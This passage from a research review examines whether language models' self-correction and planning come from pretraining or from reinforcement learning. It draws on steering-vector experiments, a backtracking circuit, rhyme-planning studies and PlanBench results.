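The drop for QwQ shows that the result depends strongly on the details of the method. If the new pattern holds, it suggests that a few vectors can largely reproduce the changes reinforcement learning makes to a base model, while training on R1's reasoning adds more that is new. Yue and colleagues found a similar contrast between distillation and reinforcement learning when they sampled many answers. A more mundane explanation is that the solutions used to train the vectors were capped at 2,048 tokens, which would have cut off many of the long chains of thought that distilled models write.

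An independent check in December 2025, Nasvytis (2025), *Reproducibility Report for ‘Base Models Know How to Reason’*, did not reproduce the original figures. It tested the smallest pair from the October version on school maths problems. The hybrid scored 19 points below its base model, compared with 3 points below in the original test. This is weak evidence against the method, because that pair had shown no benefit originally and Nasvytis graded the answers with a simpler program that missed some correct ones.

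The high recovery with Open-Reasoner-Zero is also little evidence about backtracking, because none of the categories found in its four models is for backtracking. They include several kinds of calculation, "Step-by-Step Planning" and "Problem Decomposition". The closest to self-correction is "Evaluating Options", in the largest model. The models fine-tuned on R1's reasoning do have relevant categories, such as "Reevaluation Signals", whose typical sentence is "Wait, but wait." However, steering could hardly reproduce those models' advantage.

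Steered base models can correct themselves. In Venhoff and colleagues' main example, Qwen2.5-32B is asked to find the largest possible value of |a| + |b| + |c| for a quadratic function that stays between −1 and 1. With steering, it first gets 1, writes that this seems too low, tries a = 8, b = −8 and c = 1, and reaches the correct answer, 17. Without steering, it gets the problem wrong. None of the vectors was trained specifically for checking results, so the base model may have checked its answer on its own once steering had changed the course of its reasoning, though a single chosen example cannot show how often this happens.

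### How much help the trained model gives

Venhoff and colleagues conclude that pretraining supplies most reasoning mechanisms and that later training teaches the model when to use them. One objection is that the timing in their hybrid model comes from a model that has already had the later training, so the base model never has to detect on its own that a calculation needs checking or an approach has failed.

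Timing is a large part of self-correction, which is probably why Zhang and colleagues' fixed rule for inserting "Wait" did harm. A hybrid that backtracks at the right moments would show that the base model can correct itself when cued, much as Tsui's models could after the word "Wait".

Steering only 12% of tokens may also help the base model more than the percentage suggests. In a 500-token answer with 60 steered tokens and 15 vectors to choose from, the choice of positions can convey up to about 265 bits of information and the choice of vectors another 234. The total is about 500 bits, while specifying an AIME answer takes only 10. Most of the 500 bits are probably redundant in practice, since much of the steering only starts routine calculations. Venhoff and colleagues argue that 15 vectors are too few to dictate suitable words for hundreds of different problems. They are probably right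 about individual words, but the sequence of choices could still guide the base model towards a good solution.

*Reasoning Can Be Restored by Correcting a Few Decision Tokens* (2026) let a reasoning model replace some of a base model's tokens. About 8% of tokens accounted for most of the difference between the two models, and they tended to come early in the answer. Words that signal planning made up 1.9% of the base model's ordinary text but 33.3% of the replacements. In one case, the base model could do the arithmetic but needed help deciding what to calculate, which the reasoning model provided by inserting a short check that cleared up an ambiguous sentence in the problem.

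In the October version, Venhoff and colleagues tried to separate the effect of timing from that of a general push towards the trained model's style. They used the same Qwen2.5-32B and QwQ pair and a general vector they had trained on random stretches of QwQ's reasoning.

| Steering | MATH-500 |
|---|---|
| None | 63.4% |
| General vector only | 76.8% |
| General vector, plus random vectors in place of the trained ones | 77.2% |
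| General vector, plus trained vectors from randomly chosen categories | 77.8% |
| Full method | 84.4% |

The general vector alone produced 13.4 of the 21 points gained, or nearly two thirds, without QwQ deciding what to do next. Choosing the right category at each step, rather than a random one, added another 6.6 points. A constant change in the base model's activity can therefore improve its answers a lot, which is good evidence of elicitation, and well-chosen interventions from a trained model improve them further.

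Both findings need to be qualified by how the researchers trained the vectors and prompted the models. In the revised version, they trained the vectors on solutions to 9,794 questions, and a second small network learned how strongly to apply each vector. For a base model with 1.5 billion parameters, the first layer of that network alone has about 786,000 adjustable weights (1,536 × 512). The base model's own weights never change, but the added parts learn from thousands of the trained model's solutions, so the method resembles light fine-tuning in some ways. The researchers also told the trained models to reason step by step, but gave the base models and hybrids only the question. A better prompt might therefore have recovered some of the same gap without the vectors.

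### A circuit for backtracking

*Backtracking is Decorative*, a paper for a 2026 workshop at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), examines the connection that seemed to be missing from Ward and colleagues' base model. It uses models trained with reinforcement learning and finds that they decide to change course before they write "Wait" or "Actually". In one model, it traces the decision through four parts:

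- a sensor, whose signal feeds into the decision
- an evaluator, which tracks whether the current line of reasoning is correct
- a gate, which combines the signals from the sensor and the evaluator
- an actuator, which produces the word that announces the change.

The base model already contains the sensor, evaluator and actuator, and reinforcement learning adds the gate. How the gate combines the two signals depends on the subject. The researchers' preregistered predictions of the gate's sign, positive or negative, were correct in every subject they tested.

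The gate is spread over many directions. Steering along one or a few directions did not reproduce it, but changing many together did. This could explain why a single vector never made Llama-3.1-8B backtrack, though that model's reasoning counterpart learned by imitation and may work differently. It also makes the gate harder to isolate, because a base model is less surprising when it behaves like the trained one if researchers have copied more of the trained model's activity into it.

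An evaluator inside the base model is more relevant to the origin of self-correction than an isolated "wait" in the model's output. If the evaluator works across many subjects, emergence in Krakauer and colleagues' strict sense may have happened during pretraining, before reinforcement learning made the evaluator's signal visibly affect the output.

### Whether visible backtracking raises accuracy

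The paper also reports that removing the internal signal that drives the decision to backtrack cut backtracking roughly in half without changing accuracy. This held in several model families and on both mathematical and other reasoning tasks. The paper concludes that backtracking is not part of how reinforcement learning improves reasoning.

This is stronger evidence than d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro's comparison of answers with and without a change of strategy, because here the researchers changed the backtracking itself. It also fits Zhang and colleagues' finding that few of the replacement tokens that corrected a base model's answers were words of reflection.

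However, the half that remained could include most of the useful backtracking. A small benefit would also be hard to detect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 30% of answers contain backtracking and that it changes a net 4% of those from wrong to correct. Removing half of it at random would lower accuracy by 0.15 × 0.04, or 0.6 percentage points, which is three problems in a test of 500. The model might also do the same checking without saying so, as Gandhi and colleagues' Qwen model seemed to do late in training.

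The intervention shows what backtracking contributes to a trained model, but not what it contributed during training. A model might first solve a type of problem by trying an approach, dropping it and finding another, and later learn to choose the right approach immediately. Removing backtracking after training would then do little harm, even if the model could not have learned as much without it. To test this, researchers would need to suppress the signal throughout reinforcement learning and compare the result with an ordinary run.

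Some instances of "wait" come too late to affect the answer. *Oops, Wait* (2026) tracked the probability that a model assigned to its answer and found that some instances came before this probability jumped, when the model was still extending or reconsidering its reasoning, and others came afterwards, when it was double-checking. Removing a check that would have confirmed a correct answer cannot make that answer wrong. If many of the suppressed instances were such checks, accuracy could stay the same even though the earlier instances were useful.

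The best evidence that changing course can help comes from models that reason internally instead of in text. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) tracked which answer such a model favoured at each internal step of a multiple-choice question. It counted a reversal if the model favoured one answer for at least three steps in a row, then a different one for at least three, and gave the second as its final answer. The model reversed in 32% of cases, and its accuracy was 34% higher in those than in the rest.

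The reversals themselves are more informative than that comparison, which mixes different questions. In 52% of reversals, the model switched to the correct answer. In 72%, it switched away from the wrong option most similar in meaning to the question, so at most 28% can have started from the correct answer. Reversals therefore corrected more answers than they spoiled. But they may only show that the model's initial answer improves with more computation. They need not involve the same mechanism as a written "Wait", and they could help even if writing "Wait" adds nothing.

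### Existing parts and new abilities

A signal found in a base model must have existed before fine-tuning, but finding it doesn't show which text it came from. Llama-3.1-8B could have learned to track doubtful reasoning from people correcting one another on forums, from synthetic solutions, or from text with no corrections at all. A signal that something is wrong could help predict many kinds of text, such as an argument followed by an objection. Tracing the signal to particular documents would require other methods, such as the influence estimates that Ruis and colleagues used for arithmetic.

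Researchers could narrow down the possibilities by calculating the same steering vector from checkpoints saved throughout the pretraining of an open model such as OLMo-2, then testing each vector on the finished reasoning model. If vectors from checkpoints before mid-training worked, they could not have come from the synthetic reasoning traces used in that stage. The small models that Ye, Xu and colleagues trained on maths solutions with and without corrections would allow a stricter test. If an evaluator also developed in the models that had never seen a correction, examples of backtracking would not be necessary for it to develop.

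Whether a new gate between old parts counts as a new ability depends on the definition. Yuan and colleagues count new combinations of known skills, so by their standard reinforcement learning has added one. If the question is where the ability to judge a line of reasoning came from, the answer is mostly pretraining. The two descriptions are compatible, but they lead to different expectations about a base model without a working evaluator. In such a model, reinforcement learning would have to build both the evaluator and the gate, and the circuit found so far is not evidence that it can.

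## Planning: looking ahead in activations and in written reasoning

Researchers use "planning" for two different ways a model can prepare for text it has yet to write. In internal look-ahead, the network represents a later word before it writes the words that lead up to it. In written planning, the model states subgoals, searches through options or lists a sequence of actions. A model could do either without the other, so each needs separate evidence.

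### Preparing for later words

When a network predicts a word, it can use its activations from earlier positions in the text. Next-token training therefore adjusts how the network processes each word to improve its predictions of later words as well as the next one. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, asked how much networks learn from this indirect signal.

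Earlier studies had shown that a simple classifier, given a model's activations, can partly predict words several positions ahead. Wu and colleagues give two possible explanations, of which only the first resembles planning. In "pre-caching", the network computes something because it will be useful later, even though it doesn't help with the next word. With "breadcrumbs", the network computes only what it needs for the next word, and the result happens to be useful later too.

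To measure pre-caching, the researchers used what they call myopic training, which blocks the part of the training signal that runs from later predictions back to earlier positions. A myopic model can still use its earlier activations, but training never shapes those activations for later use. They trained versions of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters and compared their prediction loss (lower is better).

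| Version of GPT-2 | Loss |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.28 |
| Myopic training | 3.40 |
| No access to earlier positions | 5.33 |

Losing access to earlier positions raised the loss by 2.05, and myopic training raised it by 0.12, about 6% as much. Most of the benefit of earlier activations therefore came from breadcrumbs.

The network did learn to prepare when an invented task required it. The correct output sometimes depended on the sines of the ten previous inputs. With ordinary training, the network calculated each sine as the input arrived, even when only 1% of outputs depended on those sines. It performed far worse with myopic training. So a network can learn to prepare for later outputs without seeing an example of a plan.

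Wu and colleagues also found that pre-caching mattered more in larger models, testing Pythia models with 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters. This evidence is weaker because they retrained models that were already pretrained, using short sequences of 64 tokens. Myopic training may have hurt the larger models more only because they had more learned behavior to disrupt.

Later work suggests that look-ahead depends on the task. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) reports that in Gemma 2, an open model from Google, pre-cached features contributed less to predicting words up to five positions ahead than features that serve the next word directly. This supports the breadcrumbs explanation for ordinary text, most of which may require little planning. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) reports that models trained on artificial tasks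 looked only a few tokens ahead when producing sentences from a formal grammar, but further ahead when finding a path through a network.

### The planned rhyme

Planning helps a model write rhyming verse, because the last word of a line has to fit both the rhyme and the sentence. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku continues the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Anthropic had guessed that Claude wrote such lines word by word, with little forethought.

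The researchers instead found features for "rabbit" and "habit" that were active at the line break, before the model wrote the second line. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit". They could also make the line end with an unrelated word, "green", by inserting a feature for it.

Most importantly, suppressing "rabbit" also changed the words before the rhyme. It removed the comparison "like a starving", which would not have led naturally to "habit". Later studies therefore distinguish forward planning, in which an early representation causes a later word, from backward planning, in which the representation also shapes the words leading up to that word.

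The study examined Claude 3.5 Haiku after fine-tuning, so it can't show whether the base model also planned rhymes. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) also point out in *What's the plan?* that the study covered few examples and that outsiders can't repeat it because the model is closed.

### Base and fine-tuned models

Maar and colleagues tested 23 open models from the Gemma 2, Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Llama 3 families, with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They compared base and instruction-tuned versions of every model except Qwen3-32B, which has no public base version. For each pair of rhymes, they calculated a steering vector and added it at a single token near the end of the first line. In one example, Gemma 2 9B followed a line ending in "wing" with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered towards rhymes with "light", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

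To test for backward planning, they deleted the first line and the last word of the second, then asked the model to supply the missing word. If the rest of the second line had been written to lead to the rhyme, the model should still choose a word that rhymes with the deleted line more often than chance. This happened in all 23 models, including the base models. The effect was generally stronger in larger models and in instruction-tuned ones.

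Instruction tuning therefore cannot be the only source of look-ahead. It is less certain that tuning improves planning itself. Tuned models also rhymed better, and planning scores rose with rhyming ability, so a model that rhymes more reliably may score higher even if it plans no further ahead.

Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, compared the two versions of Gemma-2-2B on short Python problems. They counted a feature as planning only if it met two conditions. It had to promote a later token, and suppressing it had to change the next token, change at least one token between the next and the later one, and remove the later token from the answer. They called it improvisation if a feature influenced the later token only just before the model wrote it.

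Of 60 problems that the tuned model solved, 24 could be classified as planned or improvised. The tuned model planned on 13 and improvised on 11. The base model solved all 11 improvised problems but only 7 of the 13 planned ones. If its six failures had been spread at random over the 24 problems, all six would have been among the planned ones only about 1.3% of the time. But the planned problems may also have been harder in other ways.

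One of the base model's failures shows what instruction tuning may have changed. The problem was to find the nth tetrahedral number, n(n + 1)(n + 2)/6. While writing the formula, both the base and tuned models had an active feature for the "2" in n + 2, but the base model also had one for a minus sign, which led it to a wrong formula. When the researchers suppressed the minus-sign feature, the base model wrote the correct formula, so it had the right plan along with a competing one. Nainani and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning refines planning rather than creating it.

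They also gave the tuned Gemma-2-2B the carrot line. It finished with "a crunchy habit", but using their method, they found no sign that it had planned the rhyme. A correct rhyme is therefore not enough to show that a model looked ahead.

### Larger models and the use of a plan

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, studied an even shorter plan. A model that continues "Someone who handles financial records is" with "an accountant" has to choose "an" before it writes the noun. They tested five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The two smallest always chose "a", the largest chose "an" more than 80% of the time, and the models in between improved smoothly with size.

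The medium-sized models already had part of the mechanism. When Hanna and Ameisen strengthened the features for "accountant" and similar words fivefold, models with 4 and 8 billion parameters chose "an" much more often. Small models also sometimes produced the right number without matching the earlier verb to it. When a prompt said that there were five dogs and that four left, for example, they could write "there are 1 dog". The base Llama model in Ward and colleagues' study similarly had a signal that precedes backtracking but did not use it to backtrack.

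The base models were slightly better at choosing "an" in the sentences about professions, while the fine-tuned models were much better at choosing "is" in the questions about dogs. Hanna and Ameisen attribute this to the training data, since the profession sentences resemble ordinary text and the dog questions involve arithmetic, which instruction tuning emphasises.

Even the largest of these models planned little when writing couplets. Steering changed the final rhyme about 40% of the time in the models with 8 and 14 billion parameters, but the altered lines did not lead more naturally to the new rhyme. Maar and colleagues, however, found some backward planning in every model. They tested whether a line still favours its rhyme after the first line is removed, whereas Hanna and Ameisen compared an altered line with the original while still steering the model towards the new rhyme. Maar and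 colleagues' test could therefore have detected slight preparation for the rhyme that Hanna and Ameisen's test missed.

The plan's location also matters. Changing the activations at the last word of the first line may only change the rhyme information the model retrieves at the end of the second. Changing them at the line break is a better test of whether the rhyme was planned in advance. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) tested both positions in 14 models. They copied in activations from a run in which the first line ended in a different rhyme, then counted how often the second line followed the new rhyme.

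| Model | Copied at the last word | Copied at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

In the largest model of every family, a classifier could read information about the rhyme from the activations at the line break, and it could do so more clearly as models grew. Only Gemma-3-27B used that information. Ma and Rui traced most of the effect to five attention heads, the parts of a network that copy information between positions. These heads carried the rhyme from the last word to the line break.

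Within the Gemma 3 family, this looks like emergence with scale in Wei and colleagues' sense, since the effect is absent at 12 billion parameters and strong at 27 billion. But size cannot be the whole explanation, because the 70-billion-parameter Llama model lacks the effect, and Maar and colleagues found it strongly at the line break in the older Gemma 2 9B, which is smaller than Gemma-3-12B. Both Gemma models with the effect showed it in their base and tuned versions, so something about how Google built or pretrained them is a more likely cause than fine-tuning. Ma and Rui used only five pairs of prompts, but the gap between 67% and 2% is too wide for that to matter much.

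### Plans as sequences of actions

Written planning is easier to check. In PlanBench, a set of tests by Valmeekam, Kambhampati and colleagues, a model must produce a sequence of actions that leads from a starting state to a goal. In Blocksworld, for example, it rearranges stacks of blocks by moving one block at a time. A program checks that every action is allowed and that the last one reaches the goal. A version called Mystery Blocksworld replaces the names of the actions with unrelated words, so a model cannot rely on having read about blocks.

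Models before o1 planned poorly. In *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023), Valmeekam and colleagues reported that GPT-4, the best model they tested, produced correct plans for about 12% of problems on average. Kambhampati and colleagues argued that a system that spends equal time on every token cannot reason in a principled way on its own. A reasoning model partly escapes this limit because it can write more tokens for harder problems. In *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024), Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati found that an early version of o1 solved 97.8% of the Blocksworld problems and 52.8% of the disguised versions.

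Newer models have nearly solved some of these tests. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) compares models with and without a system built around PDDL, a formal language for planning problems. It averages results over four sets of PlanBench problems, including Mystery Blocksworld and a disguised logistics task.

| Model | Alone | With the PDDL system |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 74.7% | 89.7% |
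| GPT-5-mini | 76.6% | 91.6% |
| Gemini-3-flash | about 97% | about 97% |

The trend is not uniform. GPT-5.4 solved every problem in three of the four sets with the PDDL system, but did much worse without it. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025) nevertheless reports that the strongest models perform about as well as dedicated planning programs.

The rise in PlanBench scores since o1 coincides with reinforcement learning for reasoning, but it doesn't show that reinforcement learning taught models to plan. The newer models also differ from GPT-4 in their pretraining data, their mid-training and the length of their answers. PlanBench has been public since 2022, so its problems may have entered the training data. The scores also come from finished products, with no base-model scores for comparison.

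*Chasing Progress, Not Perfection* (Huang, Cohn and Lipovetzky, 2024) compared training methods more directly, in a smaller experiment. Language models fine-tuned on solved planning problems did poorly on problems unlike those in the training set. Adding a chain of thought raised the share of plans that could be carried out without breaking a rule, but did not directly raise the share that reached the goal. Reinforcement learning with a reward for matching long unbroken stretches of a reference plan raised both.

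This reward carries more information than a right-or-wrong score, as does the partial credit in Sun and colleagues' factory puzzles. The result shows that reinforcement learning can improve planning where imitation falls short, but it doesn't show that a model would discover planning if it were rewarded only for correct outcomes.

### Execution first, strategy later

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning* that reinforcement learning first makes a model reliable at individual steps, such as arithmetic and substitution, and then improves its choice of strategy.

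To track strategy, they collected phrases of three to five words from successful solutions, grouped those with similar meanings and kept the groups that appeared in the most solutions. They counted every token in these phrases as a "planning token" and all other tokens as "execution tokens". The planning phrases include "let's try a different approach", so this measure mixes planning with backtracking.

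In several of the eight models studied, the perplexity of execution tokens fell sharply early in training, meaning the models became more certain of their routine steps. The variety of planning phrases then kept growing, along with accuracy and answer length. In models that were already strong, this early phase was short or missing. In Llama, the variety of planning phrases fell before it rose.

Wang and colleagues measure variety by entropy, which is highest when a model uses all its phrases equally often. If a model uses four phrases equally often, the entropy is 2 bits. If it uses one phrase 97% of the time and the others 1% each, the entropy is about 0.24 bits. A model that picked among the four phrases at random would also score 2 bits, so a rise in entropy does not show that the model is choosing better strategies.

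Their analysis of mistakes is better evidence. They had GPT-4o sort the models' failed answers by cause, and planning and strategy errors fell more during training than other errors did. In Qwen2.5-7B, the other errors did not fall at all. The model's arithmetic may still have improved, because an answer that used to fail through a bad strategy may now get far enough to fail through an arithmetic mistake.

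Wang and colleagues then changed GRPO to favour planning tokens. Their method, HICRA, raises each planning token's advantage by 20% of its absolute value. Their version of GRPO does not divide by the standard deviation, so if 4 of 16 answers are correct, each correct answer has an advantage of 1 − 0.25 = 0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. For planning tokens, these become 0.90 and −0.20.

| Starting model | AIME 2024 before training | After GRPO | After HICRA |
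|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3.5% | 16.3% | 18.8% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 9.4% | 24.9% | 31.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 4.2% | 8.9% | 8.3% |

The gains in the Qwen models suggest that these phrases matter, but HICRA also works partly as a bonus for talking about strategy. Suppose that all 16 answers contain the same planning phrase. Under GRPO, its advantages add up to 4 × 0.75 − 12 × 0.25 = 0, so training should not change how often it appears. Under HICRA, they add up to 4 × 0.90 − 12 × 0.20 = +1.2, so the phrase becomes more common even though it was no more frequent in correct answers than in incorrect ones. Ye, Pham and colleagues' reward for longer answers similarly favoured any habit that lengthens them.

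Wang and colleagues write that reinforcement learning rediscovers a strategic layer "inherited from the model's pre-training priors", although their title uses the word "emergent". They reason that the human solutions in the pretraining text already separate strategy from routine steps. This explanation is plausible but untested, because they did not examine or change that text.

### Whether planning follows the same pattern as self-correction

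Base models already have some internal look-ahead, and fine-tuning tends to strengthen it, as with self-correction. The comparisons so far cover instruction tuning but not reinforcement learning for reasoning, which could have a larger effect. Hanna and Ameisen point out that during pretraining, a model that wrongly predicts "a" still receives the correct "an" from the text before it has to predict the noun. In reinforcement learning, the model has to continue from its own mistake, so training favors planning more. Researchers could test this by applying Maar and colleagues' method to a base model and its zero-RL version.

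Some evidence also suggests that written planning precedes reinforcement learning. Gandhi and colleagues found subgoal setting in Qwen's answers before they trained it. Reinforcement learning does not necessarily extend a plan. In Shen and colleagues' chess models, it widened the written search without deepening it.

Researchers don't yet know whether a base model can produce long, valid sequences of actions. PlanBench would suit a comparison of base and trained models over many samples, because its checker examines every action and a model is very unlikely to guess a long, valid plan.

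How planning in activations relates to planning in written reasoning is also unknown. In Ma and Rui's couplets, the rhyme came about eight tokens after the line break, while a plan for a mathematical solution may have to guide thousands of tokens. A model that writes "I'll first find the sum of the two side lengths" may already represent the steps that follow, or it may work them out only later, using the written sentence. Researchers could test this by changing the activations behind the sentence, leaving its words in place, and checking whether the model still follows the plan.
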